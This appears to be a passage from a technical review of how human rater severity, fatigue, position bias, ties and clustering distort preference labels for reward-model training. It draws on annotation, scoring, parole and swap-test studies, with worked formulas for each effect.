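| Rater is 0.5 logits harsher on both answers | 1 | 73% |
| Consistency falls by half | 0.5 | 62% |
| Lean of 0.2 logits helps the better answer | 1.2 | 77% |
| Lean of 0.2 logits hurts the better answer | 0.8 | 69% |
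| Taste for length gives the worse answer 0.6 logits | 0.4 | 60% |
| Consistency falls by half and a lean of 0.2 logits hurts the better answer | 0.3 | 57% |

The last row shows how fatigue could make position matter more even if the lean stays the same. For a rater with normal consistency, a lean of 0.2 logits can outweigh a quality gap of up to 0.2. If consistency falls by half, the same lean can outweigh a gap of up to 0.4, so position decides more close calls. For a rater who has stopped reading, c is zero, and the choice depends only on the lean and any taste for obvious features, such as length.

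Consistency can also rise. Thurstone thought seeing two things together might exaggerate the difference between them, just as a tall person looks taller beside a short one. In this equation, such a contrast would increase c and make the better answer win more often.

A general loss of consistency is fairly easy to correct for. If it affects all labels equally, the reward model learns smaller gaps between answers but ranks the answers in the same order. In the standard theory of the final training step, the trained model depends on the reward gap divided by λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer whose reward gaps are all half as large as they should be can therefore halve λ and get the same trained model.

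A loss that affects only some labels is harder to repair. If a vendor always schedules legal questions at the end of a shift, the reward model may learn smaller gaps for legal answers than for others, and the final training step will do less to improve them. The developer could not fix this by changing λ, because λ applies to all topics.

The equation also treats each label as independent of the ones before it. Bramley doubts that this holds for examination scripts, because raters are likely to remember scripts they have already seen. Pollitt is less concerned and reports that designs that appear to break the assumption have shown no statistical sign of a problem. For AI answers, the effect of an earlier item depends on what it changes. A run of excellent answers may lower a rater's opinion of the next two equally, which doesn't affect the choice between them. But a rater who has just found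 an invented reference in one answer may check the references in the next pair more carefully, which changes w and can change the choice.

### Ties, "both are bad" and strength ratings

Severity cancels only if the rater has to choose. Any other option needs a cut-off, and raters can put the cut-off in different places.

To call a tie, a rater must decide how small a difference is too small to count. Bramley calls this the "zero width" problem, after the middle category in the exam boards' older method, which analysts coded as zero. If examiners use "same standard" broadly enough, a study is almost certain to find no difference between the boards. The boards' paired comparisons did not allow ties, and examiners in some studies were told to toss a coin if they couldn't decide.

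Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, provide a model that shows how this works for AI preference labels. The reward gap between two answers falls somewhere on a line, and thresholds divide the line into regions such as "slightly better", "equal" and "slightly worse". The chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(t - g) - \sigma(-t - g)$$

where g is the gap in quality and the region for ties runs from −t to t. Their method estimates one set of thresholds for the whole dataset, but nothing guarantees that all raters share it. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 logits. A decisive rater with t = 0.2 declares a tie 9% of the time, and a cautious one with t = 1 does so 44% of the time.

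Neither of the usual ways to handle ties removes the difference between these raters. The true gap is 0.5 logits for both. If the developer discards ties, the estimated gap is 0.55 logits from the decisive rater's remaining labels and 0.73 from the cautious rater's, because the cautious rater mostly makes a choice when A seems clearly better. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer, the estimates are 0.50 and 0.40.

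A "both are bad" option makes a rater's severity matter again, because the rater compares each answer with a minimum standard. Suppose two answers have qualities of 1 and 0 logits, and an average rater's minimum is 0. If the rater's chance errors about the two answers are independent, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 finds both unacceptable about 7% of the time, and a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5 does so about 24% of the time. If the developer removed the option, the two raters would pick the better answer equally often.

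If raters become harsher over several weeks and nothing else changes, they should choose "both are bad" more often, while models' win rates in the remaining votes should change much less. This pattern gives a way to recognise a change in severity, and public votes on chatbots make it possible to test the prediction.

Ratings of how much better an answer is have a similar weakness. Afsharrad and colleagues describe an existing training method that gives the strongest preferences three times the weight of the weakest. If one rater readily says "significantly better" where another says "slightly better", the first can have up to three times as much influence on the reward model, even though they choose the same answers. A rater who drifts towards the ends of the scale would gain influence in the same way.

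### Why balancing the order is not a complete cure

The usual remedy for a position effect is to put each answer first half the time. Liu and colleagues show that this removes the direction of the lean but leaves another problem. If one answer is better by x logits and each order is equally likely, the average chance of choosing it is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(cx + \ell) + \sigma(cx - \ell)\big]$$

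If the answers are equally good, x is zero and the average is exactly 50%, so the lean favours neither answer. But the average also responds less to quality. Around x = 0, the log-odds of choosing the better answer increase with x at a rate of

$$c \times \text{sech}^2(\ell/2) = c \times 4p(1 - p)$$

where p is the chance that the rater picks the first of two equally good answers. Without a lean, p is 0.5 and the rate is simply c. With a lean of 1 logit, p is 0.73 and the rate is 0.79c. A model that ignores position would therefore underestimate the rater's consistency by about 21%.

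If the gap between two answers is 1 logit and a rater leans toward the first answer by another 1 logit, the better answer wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Its average across the two orders is 69%, compared with 73% for a rater with no lean. An analyst who ignores position would estimate the gap at 0.80 logits instead of 1.

The loss of information is small when a rater leans weakly toward one position, and it grows quickly as the lean strengthens. It is only about 1% for a lean of 0.2 logits, but 64% for a rater who picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time.

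Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on data from 18 AI judges. They estimated each judge's lean on one set of prompts and measured its consistency on another, once with a position term in the statistical model and once without. Three judges had no usable ratio between the two measurements. For the other 15, the loss closely matched the formula, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios. Averaging each judge's results over both orders of a pair did not fully solve the problem. One judge, Llama-4-Scout, still had only 54% of the consistency measured with the position term.

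The algebra also applies to people, but these measurements do not show how strongly people favour one position. Some of the AI judges had an extreme preference. One of them saw the same pairs in both orders and chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgements. If human raters have a much weaker preference, the loss could be negligible.

A developer could mistake a rater's lean towards one side for carelessness. In one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, a judge ranked second from the bottom of 20 for consistency when the model ignored position, and 15th when it included position. A developer who dismisses raters with low estimated consistency could lose people who judge quality well but strongly favour the left side. If a rater's lean grows during a session, a model without a position term will show falling consistency, which looks like fatigue.

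Recording the position and adding it to the model corrects the estimate but does not restore all the lost information. For two closely matched answers, the information in each label is proportional to 4p(1 − p). With a lean of 1 logit, 1,000 labels on such pairs carry about as much information as 786 labels from raters without a lean.

The same flattening can occur when raters lean in different directions. If half lean left and half lean right, each by 1 logit, the pool has no overall lean, but its average follows the formula for m(x) exactly. Opposing tastes have a similar effect. If half the raters give a longer answer a bonus of 1 logit and half give it an equal penalty, the average label shows no preference for length and is less informative about quality.

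### From a shared shift to a trained model

If most raters share a taste, such as a preference for warmer answers, it does not average out. It is also harder to balance than a position effect, because the developer controls where an answer appears but not how warm it is compared with the other answer.

A taste that every rater shares can be indistinguishable from quality in comparison data. Liu and colleagues give an example with two models and two AI judges. In one case, the models are equally good and the judges are impartial. In the other, one model is better by 1 logit, but both judges are biased against it by 1 logit. Each model has a 50% chance of winning any comparison in both cases, so more votes from the same judges would not show which case is true. The developer needs a judge without the bias or some outside evidence of quality.

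Suppose, as in the earlier example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, that raters under strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If the preference for a comforting answer over a plain one rises by 15 points in a fifth of the labels, the overall preference rises from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 logits, and the final training step multiplies the comforting answer's relative odds by e^(0.12/λ).

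The result depends heavily on λ, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk leave open. If λ is 0.1, the factor is 3.3, and a model that originally gave the two answers equally often would now give the comforting one 77% of the time, although raters preferred it 53% of the time. If λ is 1, the model would also give it 53% of the time, so it would reproduce the raters' bias without amplifying it. If λ is 0.05, the factor is 11.

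The size of a shift in logits also depends on the starting percentage. If raters already preferred the comforting answer 80% of the time, a shift to 83% would add 0.20 logits instead of 0.12, because the same change in percentage corresponds to more logits near 0% or 100%.

The final training step also amplifies real differences in quality. Suppose the plain answer is better by 0.5 logits and λ is 0.1. The trained model would then give the comforting answer about 0.7% of the time without the shift and about 2.2% with it. A bias of this size would therefore mainly affect choices between answers that raters otherwise consider about equally good, such as two tones for the same advice.

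The calculation also describes an ideal case. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once and does not fit any of them exactly. Real training also usually stops before it reaches the theoretical solution. The bias could be smaller than the formula predicts. It could also spread to other topics if the reward model learns to reward comforting phrases in general.

### What clustering changes

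Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of prompts may make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research to show how much this reduces the information in their labels:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two raters in the same cluster. If each rater gives one label, dividing the total number of raters by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

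The correlation lowers precision but does not change the average shift. In the example above, raters choose the comforting answer 53% of the time whether or not their errors are correlated. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error of a 50% preference is 1.6 percentage points, so a developer might notice a 3-point shift, which is nearly two standard errors. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the developer could not distinguish the same shift from chance.

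Clustering also makes chance errors larger in any single dataset. If each vendor's raters have good and bad months that balance out in the long run, a developer who collects all the labels in one month from five vendors samples only five of those months, and they may happen to be mostly good or mostly bad.

Hiring more people from the same vendors would barely help. With five vendors and a within-vendor correlation of 0.1, the raters cannot be equivalent to more than 50 independent raters, even if each vendor supplies thousands of people. Adding five more vendors of the original size would double the equivalent number from 48 to 96. But if strain pushes raters at all the vendors in the same direction, adding vendors would only give a more precise estimate of the biased preference.

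The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, like the share of labels under strain and the 15-point shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured this correlation directly among RLHF raters. The right value of λ depends on the developer and the scale of the reward scores. The formulas show how the quantities combine, but not whether the effect in a real training set is large, small or zero.

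### Random and systematic errors in training experiments

Researchers can test part of this theory by changing labels on purpose and training models on the result. In the simplest case they reverse a random share ε of the labels. The chance of seeing a preference for the better answer then changes from P to

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)P$$

If 10% of labels flip, a preference of 73% becomes 68%. The better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. For closely matched answers, the measured gap should fall by half when 25% of labels flip.

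In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset and trained two reward models of different sizes. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell by half at 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one, while theory predicts 25%. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the usual measure of a reward model, how often it picks the answer that people preferred, by only 0.9 percentage points.

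Wu also tested such reward models by having each one choose among 64 answers that another model had written to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model picked the answer it scored highest. A reward model trained on labels with 50% reversed did no better than choosing at random. The scores it gave its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

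Randomly reversing half of the original labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its reward model score from 0.16 to 0.39. Theory predicts that random flips favour no kind of answer on average, but a reward model that can learn little about quality may rely on simple features instead, so heavy random noise could produce a systematic bias.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Wu reversed 30% of the labels and found that reversing the pairs with the widest gaps left the reward model's signal largely intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. A rater's small lean or taste changes the most choices when two answers are close in quality, so rater effects tend to cause the more harmful errors. Pollitt recommends giving raters closely matched pairs for efficiency, because each choice then provides the most information, but distortions also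 do the most harm in those pairs.

Systematic errors can also distort the preferences a model learns. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used a simple simulated preference model to compare random label flips with flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. It measured error in the direction of the learned preferences, meaning the relative importance they gave to different features. The average error was about 0.15 with correct labels, 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with feature-dependent flips.

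A standard correction, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, made the estimated strength of the preferences more accurate but did not improve their direction in either case. This matches the distinction between lower consistency and a shared taste, because rescaling can correct preferences that are too weak but not preferences that point the wrong way.

Systematic distortions can do less harm than random ones. If every rater began to say "significantly better" where they used to say "slightly better", the labels would exaggerate the gap between answers, but the same answer would still win each comparison. With random labels, the worse answer would often win.

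Raters' real errors probably fall between random flips and a shift that all raters share. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a model in which the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two answers relate to each other, and it mentions distraction as one cause. For example, a distracted rater might judge two short recipes correctly but miss an error deep in a long legal answer. The model could capture this pattern, but Luo and colleagues point out that the method gives the right result only if its assumptions about when flips occur are correct.

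Luo and colleagues also tried to find and correct individual flips. Their method first trains a language model on all the labels, then gives less weight to those the model strongly contradicts. After ordinary training on labels with 10%, 20% and 30% flipped at random, a model won 46%, 42% and 35% of comparisons against one trained on the original labels. With the correction, it won 53% to 55% at every level.

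This is a strong result for random flips, but the method's success did not depend on identifying most of them. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of its flags were right. There is also a limit to what any such method can do with one label per pair. Even if an analyst knew the true gap between two answers and half of all labels were flipped, the chance of misclassifying a label would be at least

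$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|g|}}$$

where g is the gap in logits. This is 5% for a gap of 3 logits, 27% for a gap of 1 and 50% for equally good answers. Flips are therefore hardest to detect in the close pairs, where Wu found that they do the most damage.

A shared shift is a different problem for this method, which needs a first model that is roughly right so that wrong labels stand out against it. Luo and colleagues note that label flips that depend on a feature can break this requirement even when they affect only a minority of labels. If strained raters consistently favour comforting answers, the first model may learn to favour them too. The method would then treat labels that fit the shift as correct and give less weight to those from raters who resisted it.

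## Controlled experiments on order, position and long sessions

The theory doesn't determine its most important quantities, such as how far a rater's consistency falls during a long session and how strongly people prefer one side of the screen. Experiments can measure both by varying one condition, such as the order of the items, and randomizing the rest.

### Why the order has to be random

A well-known study of Israeli parole hearings shows the risk of not randomising case order. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within a session and returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges out, so they fall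 back on the easier answer, which is to refuse.

The order of the cases depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. Danziger and colleagues argued that this order was unrelated to the merits of the cases, since the lawyers couldn't see the hearings and the judges didn't know which case was next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer, so this order would produce a decline even if the judges never tired. It can't explain the whole decline, because even perfect sorting by representation would only lower the success rate from 35% to 15%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after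 they controlled for representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favourable rulings can become less frequent during a session even when cases come in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge with a few minutes left before lunch, who can guess a case's length from the thickness of its file, might start a short case but leave a long one until after the break. The last places in a session therefore go mainly to short cases, which are more often refusals, and the postponed long case comes first in the next session. When Glöckner simulated a judge who works this way and never tires, the success rate fell steeply within each session, much as it did in the real data.

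This explanation works only if the judge has some idea of what is coming. When Glöckner removed that foresight from the simulation, the decline disappeared. A decline returned when Glöckner also reproduced two details of the original data: the researchers had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, and successive rulings tended slightly to resemble each other.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% is more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. By contrast, when 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, the average effect was close to zero. The judges may well have been tired, but the parole data can't show how much that affected their decisions.

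A rater who avoids long legal answers late in a shift could create the same illusion in preference data, so shuffling the pairs is not enough if raters can skip items or stop when they like. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of loan decisions at a bank, was less exposed to this problem because an electronic queue decided which case each credit officer handled next. The researchers also checked whether the time of day predicted repayment, which would have suggested that riskier cases arrived at certain hours.

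### Fifty tweets in a row

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested whether an item's place in a batch affects its label. They randomly divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50 and shuffled each batch. They recruited 908 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each person took one batch and decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. About fifteen people labelled each batch, three with each of five screen designs, which gave 44,550 labels for each question.

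Raters applied both labels less often as the batch went on. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Across the whole study, they applied the hate speech label about 30% of the time and the offensive label about 56%, so these declines are roughly 0.13 and 0.18 logits.

Both "offensive" and "hate speech" labels became rarer, which a general loss of consistency doesn't explain well. If raters had stopped reading and clicked at random, both rates should have moved towards 50%, making "offensive" labels rarer but "hate speech" labels more common. Raters may have become more tolerant of ugly language as they got used to it, or they may have slipped into answering "no" without much thought.

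Every rater saw the tweets in a batch in the same random order, so researchers cannot compare how raters judged the same tweet early and late, or separate the effect of a tweet's position from the effect of the tweet just before it. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that a failure of the randomisation could have caused the decline.

The published tests probably overstate the certainty too. Their standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. But each tweet received fifteen labels, so a few especially hateful tweets that happened to land early in their batches would each have affected fifteen labels. If two raters' labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect formula used earlier for raters who share a vendor gives 5.2, and the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in "hate speech" labels would then be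 only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance. The decline in "offensive" labels would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is stronger evidence but not overwhelming. Giving each rater a separate random order would have avoided most of this problem with almost no extra work.

### Screen layout and the order of questions

An earlier paper on the same data, *Annotation Sensitivity*, focused on the five screen designs. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned raters to the designs and compared how often they used each label. The table shows these rates and the change from the first tweet to the fiftieth, in percentage points, based on Beck and colleagues' estimated slopes. An asterisk marks changes that were significant in the published tests.

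| Screen design | "Hate speech" | Change over batch | "Offensive" | Change over batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | −1.9 | 51.6% | −5.9* |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | −1.5 | 58.8% | −5.3* |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | −3.4* | 58.5% | −6.8* |
| Hate speech for all 50 tweets, then offensive language for all 50 | 33.5% | −1.5 | 54.4% | −0.8 |
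| Offensive language for all 50 tweets, then hate speech for all 50 | 31.8% | −5.8* | 59.0% | −3.2 |

Screen layout affected the labels at least as much as labelling fifty tweets did. Asking about hate speech and offensive language on two screens instead of one raised the share of "offensive" labels by about 7 percentage points. When raters went through the whole batch twice, once for each question, they used each label less in the second pass than other raters did in the first: 54.4% instead of 59.0% for offensive language, and 31.8% instead of 33.5% for hate speech. An earlier experiment by the same group, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a larger difference, with raters labelling 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

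Beck and colleagues consider fatigue or boredom a possible cause of the decline, but the evidence is mixed. Fatigue should show most clearly in the last two designs, where raters had already judged 50 tweets when they began the second pass. The second-pass label fell by 5.8 points in one of these designs but by only 0.8 in the other. Raters who saw both questions on one screen had half as many screens, yet their "offensive" labels declined about as much as those of raters with two screens per tweet. Each change in the table has a standard error of about 1.7 points even by the published method, so the differences between designs may be due to chance.

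Kern and colleagues also trained language models on the labels from each design and tested them on a mixture of labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Models were worse at predicting the "offensive" labels that raters had given in a second pass, and the researchers suggest fatigue may be why. Models were not similarly worse at predicting second-pass "hate speech" labels.

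A developer who redesigns the rating screen halfway through a project could easily mistake the resulting change in ratings for rater drift. Recording the date of every interface change is therefore as useful as recording the date of every guideline change.

### Long scoring shifts

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring speaking responses* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) covered full working days of paid rating, which are much longer than a batch of fifty tweets. Its 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of TOEFL iBT, an English test for university applicants. The raters worked under four schedules, which differed in total scoring time per day and in how long raters worked without changing task.

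The recordings included 5,446 with scores agreed in advance, so the researchers could measure errors directly, whereas Wolfe and colleagues had to infer fatigue from the scatter of the scores.

Raters with shorter days or shorter sessions were faster, more accurate and more consistent on average. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day, in three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, so scores from the longer schedules were still useful. The differences between schedules may have been small. If each schedule had a quarter of the agreed recordings and raters scored about 80% of them correctly, a gap of about 3 percentage points would be statistically significant, or a somewhat larger gap after accounting for differences between individual raters.

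This is better evidence of fatigue than the tweet experiment because it measures errors, not a change in how often raters use a label. A tired rater can lose accuracy by becoming harsher or more erratic, but the finding about consistency suggests that at least some of the loss came from erratic scoring.

One small study reports fatigue in preference labelling itself. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, randomly split 15 professional raters into three groups of five. One group chose between two answers, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each answer. The reported "quality degradation rate" was 0.08 per hour for the two-way choice, 0.06 for the five-point scale and 0.03 for the sliders. The slider group was also the fastest, at 38 seconds per example compared with 45 for the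 two-way choice.

These figures are weak evidence. Du doesn't define the quality measure or give a margin of error, and with five people per group, one or two unusually careful raters could produce the whole difference. If 0.08 means 8 percentage points of accuracy per hour, a rater who started at 90% would be no better than chance after five hours, which is hard to reconcile with the high accuracy of the speaking-test raters. Setting several sliders also took less time than making one choice, which is surprising and may mean that the slider group contained faster workers.

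### Swapping the two answers

Position is much easier to study than fatigue, because a researcher can show the same pair in both orders. *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (2022) warns against using a fixed order in visual comparisons. If the new method is always on the right, participants may work out which one it is and choose it to please the researchers. They may also get into the habit of clicking on the right without comparing the images.

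*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the order of answers affects human raters as well as AI judges. Crowd workers compared 750 pairs of AI answers to questions, in both orders. The researchers counted how often a rater chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer after the swap. They calculated this share separately for the first and second positions and published the larger one for the human raters, 20%.

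Ordinary inconsistency, without any position effect, could produce the human result of 20%. A rater who has no lean toward either position and picks the better answer 72% of the time would choose the first position both times in 0.72 × 0.28, or 20%, of pairs. A rater who flips a coin would do so in 25% of pairs.

The two shares together would separate the lean from inconsistency. In the equation for P(A) given earlier, and if the rater judges the two orders independently,

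$$\frac{\text{share choosing first both times}}{\text{share choosing second both times}} = e^{2\ell}$$

where ℓ is the lean towards the first answer in logits. Quality cancels, because it helps the first answer in one order and hurts it equally in the other. This works for any mixture of easy and hard pairs as long as the lean is the same throughout. For Vicuna, one of the AI judges in the study, the shares were 32% and 17%, which gives a lean of about 0.32 logits. If the human raters' other share was 15%, their lean was 0.14 logits towards whichever position they favoured. If it was also 20%, they had no overall lean, although individual raters could still have favoured opposite sides.

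A larger dataset suggests a position effect of similar size. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair of AI answers. Their combined ratings favored the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. If position caused the whole difference, it shifted the combined labels toward the second answer by about 0.13 logits. A shift of that size would lose less than half a percent of the information in labels on closely matched pairs, according to the formula in the theory section.

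This was not a swap test, however, and Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Raters also scored each answer separately, and the second answer got the higher score more often than the first, by a similar margin. This could be because the second answers were better or because raters were more impressed by what they read last. Most of the imbalance was among pairs where raters called one answer "slightly better", where a weak position effect should be easiest to see.

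In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), raters scored several translations on one screen, and position also had very little effect. The quality of the neighbouring translations had a small but consistent effect, the kind of contrast Thurstone suspected. A translation scored about 0.5 points lower when shown beside one from a stronger model, which was less than the typical difference between models.

The evidence suggests that people lean only slightly towards one position, probably by 0.1 or 0.2 logits on average. The extreme leans of the AI judges described earlier are a poor guide to human behaviour. None of these studies reports whether the lean grows later in a working day, when raters may be reading less carefully.

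### The same paintings judged by scores and by pairs

The theory predicts that raters who disagree about scores may still agree about choices. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected data that seem ideal for testing this. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, split into three panels of five, judged 150 works on five criteria, such as composition and colour. Each panel covered a different type of painting. The specialists first scored each painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days and then compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

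Scores differed widely between raters. Average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. In the comparisons, raters chose painting A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time.

Every rater chose A more than half the time, but this may not be a position effect. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether they randomized which painting appeared as A. If the better painting was more often A, careful raters would also choose A more often. The three panels judged different paintings, so some of the variation in both scores and choices may come from the paintings. Raters varied in their use of ties, from none to 25.7% of comparisons, which is direct evidence for the earlier point that they differ in how small a difference they count as a tie.

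The two ranges also can't show which method is more reliable, because one is in points on a scale and the other in percentages. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by turning each specialist's judgements into a ranking. Agreement between the rankings, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.795 for pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for scores, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. They also converted the scores into choices on the same pairs. All five panel members agreed on 28.7% of pairs when the choices came from scores and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly.

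Direct comparisons probably have this advantage because they can pick up smaller differences, while a five-point scale gives many of the 50 paintings in a category the same score. Differences in severity can't explain it, because a specialist who gives every painting one point less still produces the same ranking, so severity affected neither measure. Each painting also appeared in about 24 pairs but had only one score per criterion from each specialist. Pairs kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, so the extra judgements can't fully explain it. Familiarity with the paintings may also have helped, because the comparisons always came second.

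The extra precision was expensive. The specialists spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and 7 hours on the scores.

### From absolute verdicts to preference labels

In most of these experiments, people made absolute judgments, such as whether to grant parole, whether a tweet is hateful or what score a speaker deserves. A change in a rater's severity affects all of these judgments but should cancel out when the rater has to choose between two responses. An option such as "both are bad" is also an absolute judgment, so the tweet experiment is more relevant to it than the swap tests.

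However, the decline in the tweet experiment would not always cancel out between the two answers in a pair. If raters become more tolerant of insults during a session, and only one answer contains an insult, that answer gains an advantage. A change of 0.18 logits would turn an even split at the start of the session into 54% to 46% in favour of the insulting answer. Safety labels often involve such pairs, so long sessions of offensive material deserve more concern than they would if changes in severity always cancelled out.

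Fatigue that makes raters erratic carries over more directly to comparisons, since a rater who misses errors when judging one answer at a time will probably miss them when judging two. The size of the effect is uncertain because two long answers take more effort to read than a tweet and could tire raters sooner, but seeing both on the screen may make some errors easier to notice.

The swap tests apply most directly to AI preference data because their task is already a choice between two AI answers. They could also help to measure fatigue if raters judged swapped pairs both early and late in a shift. A fall in consistency would raise both the share of pairs where raters chose the first position twice and the share where they chose the second position twice, but leave the ratio of these shares unchanged. A growing preference for one position would change the ratio.

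## Studies that ask the same rater twice

Unlike a swap test, an exact repeat changes only the time at which a rater judges a pair. Test–retest agreement, the share of choices that stay the same, reflects the combined effect of slips, temporary states and real changes of mind.

Agreement can also overstate a rater's reliability. Raters may remember their first choice and repeat it to be consistent. A rater who is equally exhausted on both days may make the same biased choice twice.

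### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose a rater has a usual answer for each pair and departs from it with probability ε, independently each time. The two choices match if the rater departs from the usual answer on neither occasion or on both:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}\right)$$

With 68% agreement, the square root is 0.6 and the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate is lower than the 32% disagreement because a flip on either occasion can make the two answers differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) mentions noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but that noise can include disagreement between people, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

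The formula assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. If raters choose between the two responses at random on 64% of pairs and always give the same answer on the rest, agreement is also 68%, but the average flip rate is 32%. With independent flips, 68% agreement implies an average flip rate between 20% and 32%.

In the Bradley–Terry model, when one answer is better than another by 1.39 logits, a rater picks it 80% of the time. A rater who followed the model perfectly would therefore make the same choice both times on 68% of such pairs, without being tired or careless. So a 20% flip rate doesn't mean that 20% of the labels are wrong.

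### Repeated choices between AI answers

The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and only one answer in each pair used facts about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them.

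Agreement was 74% (34 of 46) where people had first called an answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better", which convert to flip rates of 15% and 29%. Weak preferences should be less stable, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so this sample can't establish that they are. The overall figure is imprecise too. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which corresponds to flip rates from 31% down to 12%.

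The flip-rate formula also assumes that raters have only two options. These raters could also say "about the same", and a tie the second time counted as a change from the original preference. In the main dataset, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 changes, and the flip rate among the remaining comparisons would be only about 9%.

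The researchers note that their reward model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 73.9% agreement on repeats. But a model's accuracy can exceed repeat agreement. If raters depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 85% of the time. Repeat agreement is lower because it compares two unstable choices, while the model's prediction is compared with only one.

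### Repeated choices between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) collected far more repeated choices, though not about AI answers. In each session, people saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the patients' sides and the order of the features were shuffled each time. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and 404 people completed at least three of them.

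On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the advantages were evenly balanced.

These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, which is different from how often their answers on two occasions would disagree. Someone who picks patient A five times and patient B once has a departure rate of 17%, but two of those six answers drawn at random would differ 33% of the time. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, answers on two occasions would disagree 32% of the time, as in the memory study. If a few very unstable people made most of the departures, the disagreement rate would be closer to 20%.

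The measure also understates extreme instability, because it defines the usual answer as whichever one the person gave more often. Someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would appear to depart from their usual answer about 34% of the time instead of 50%.

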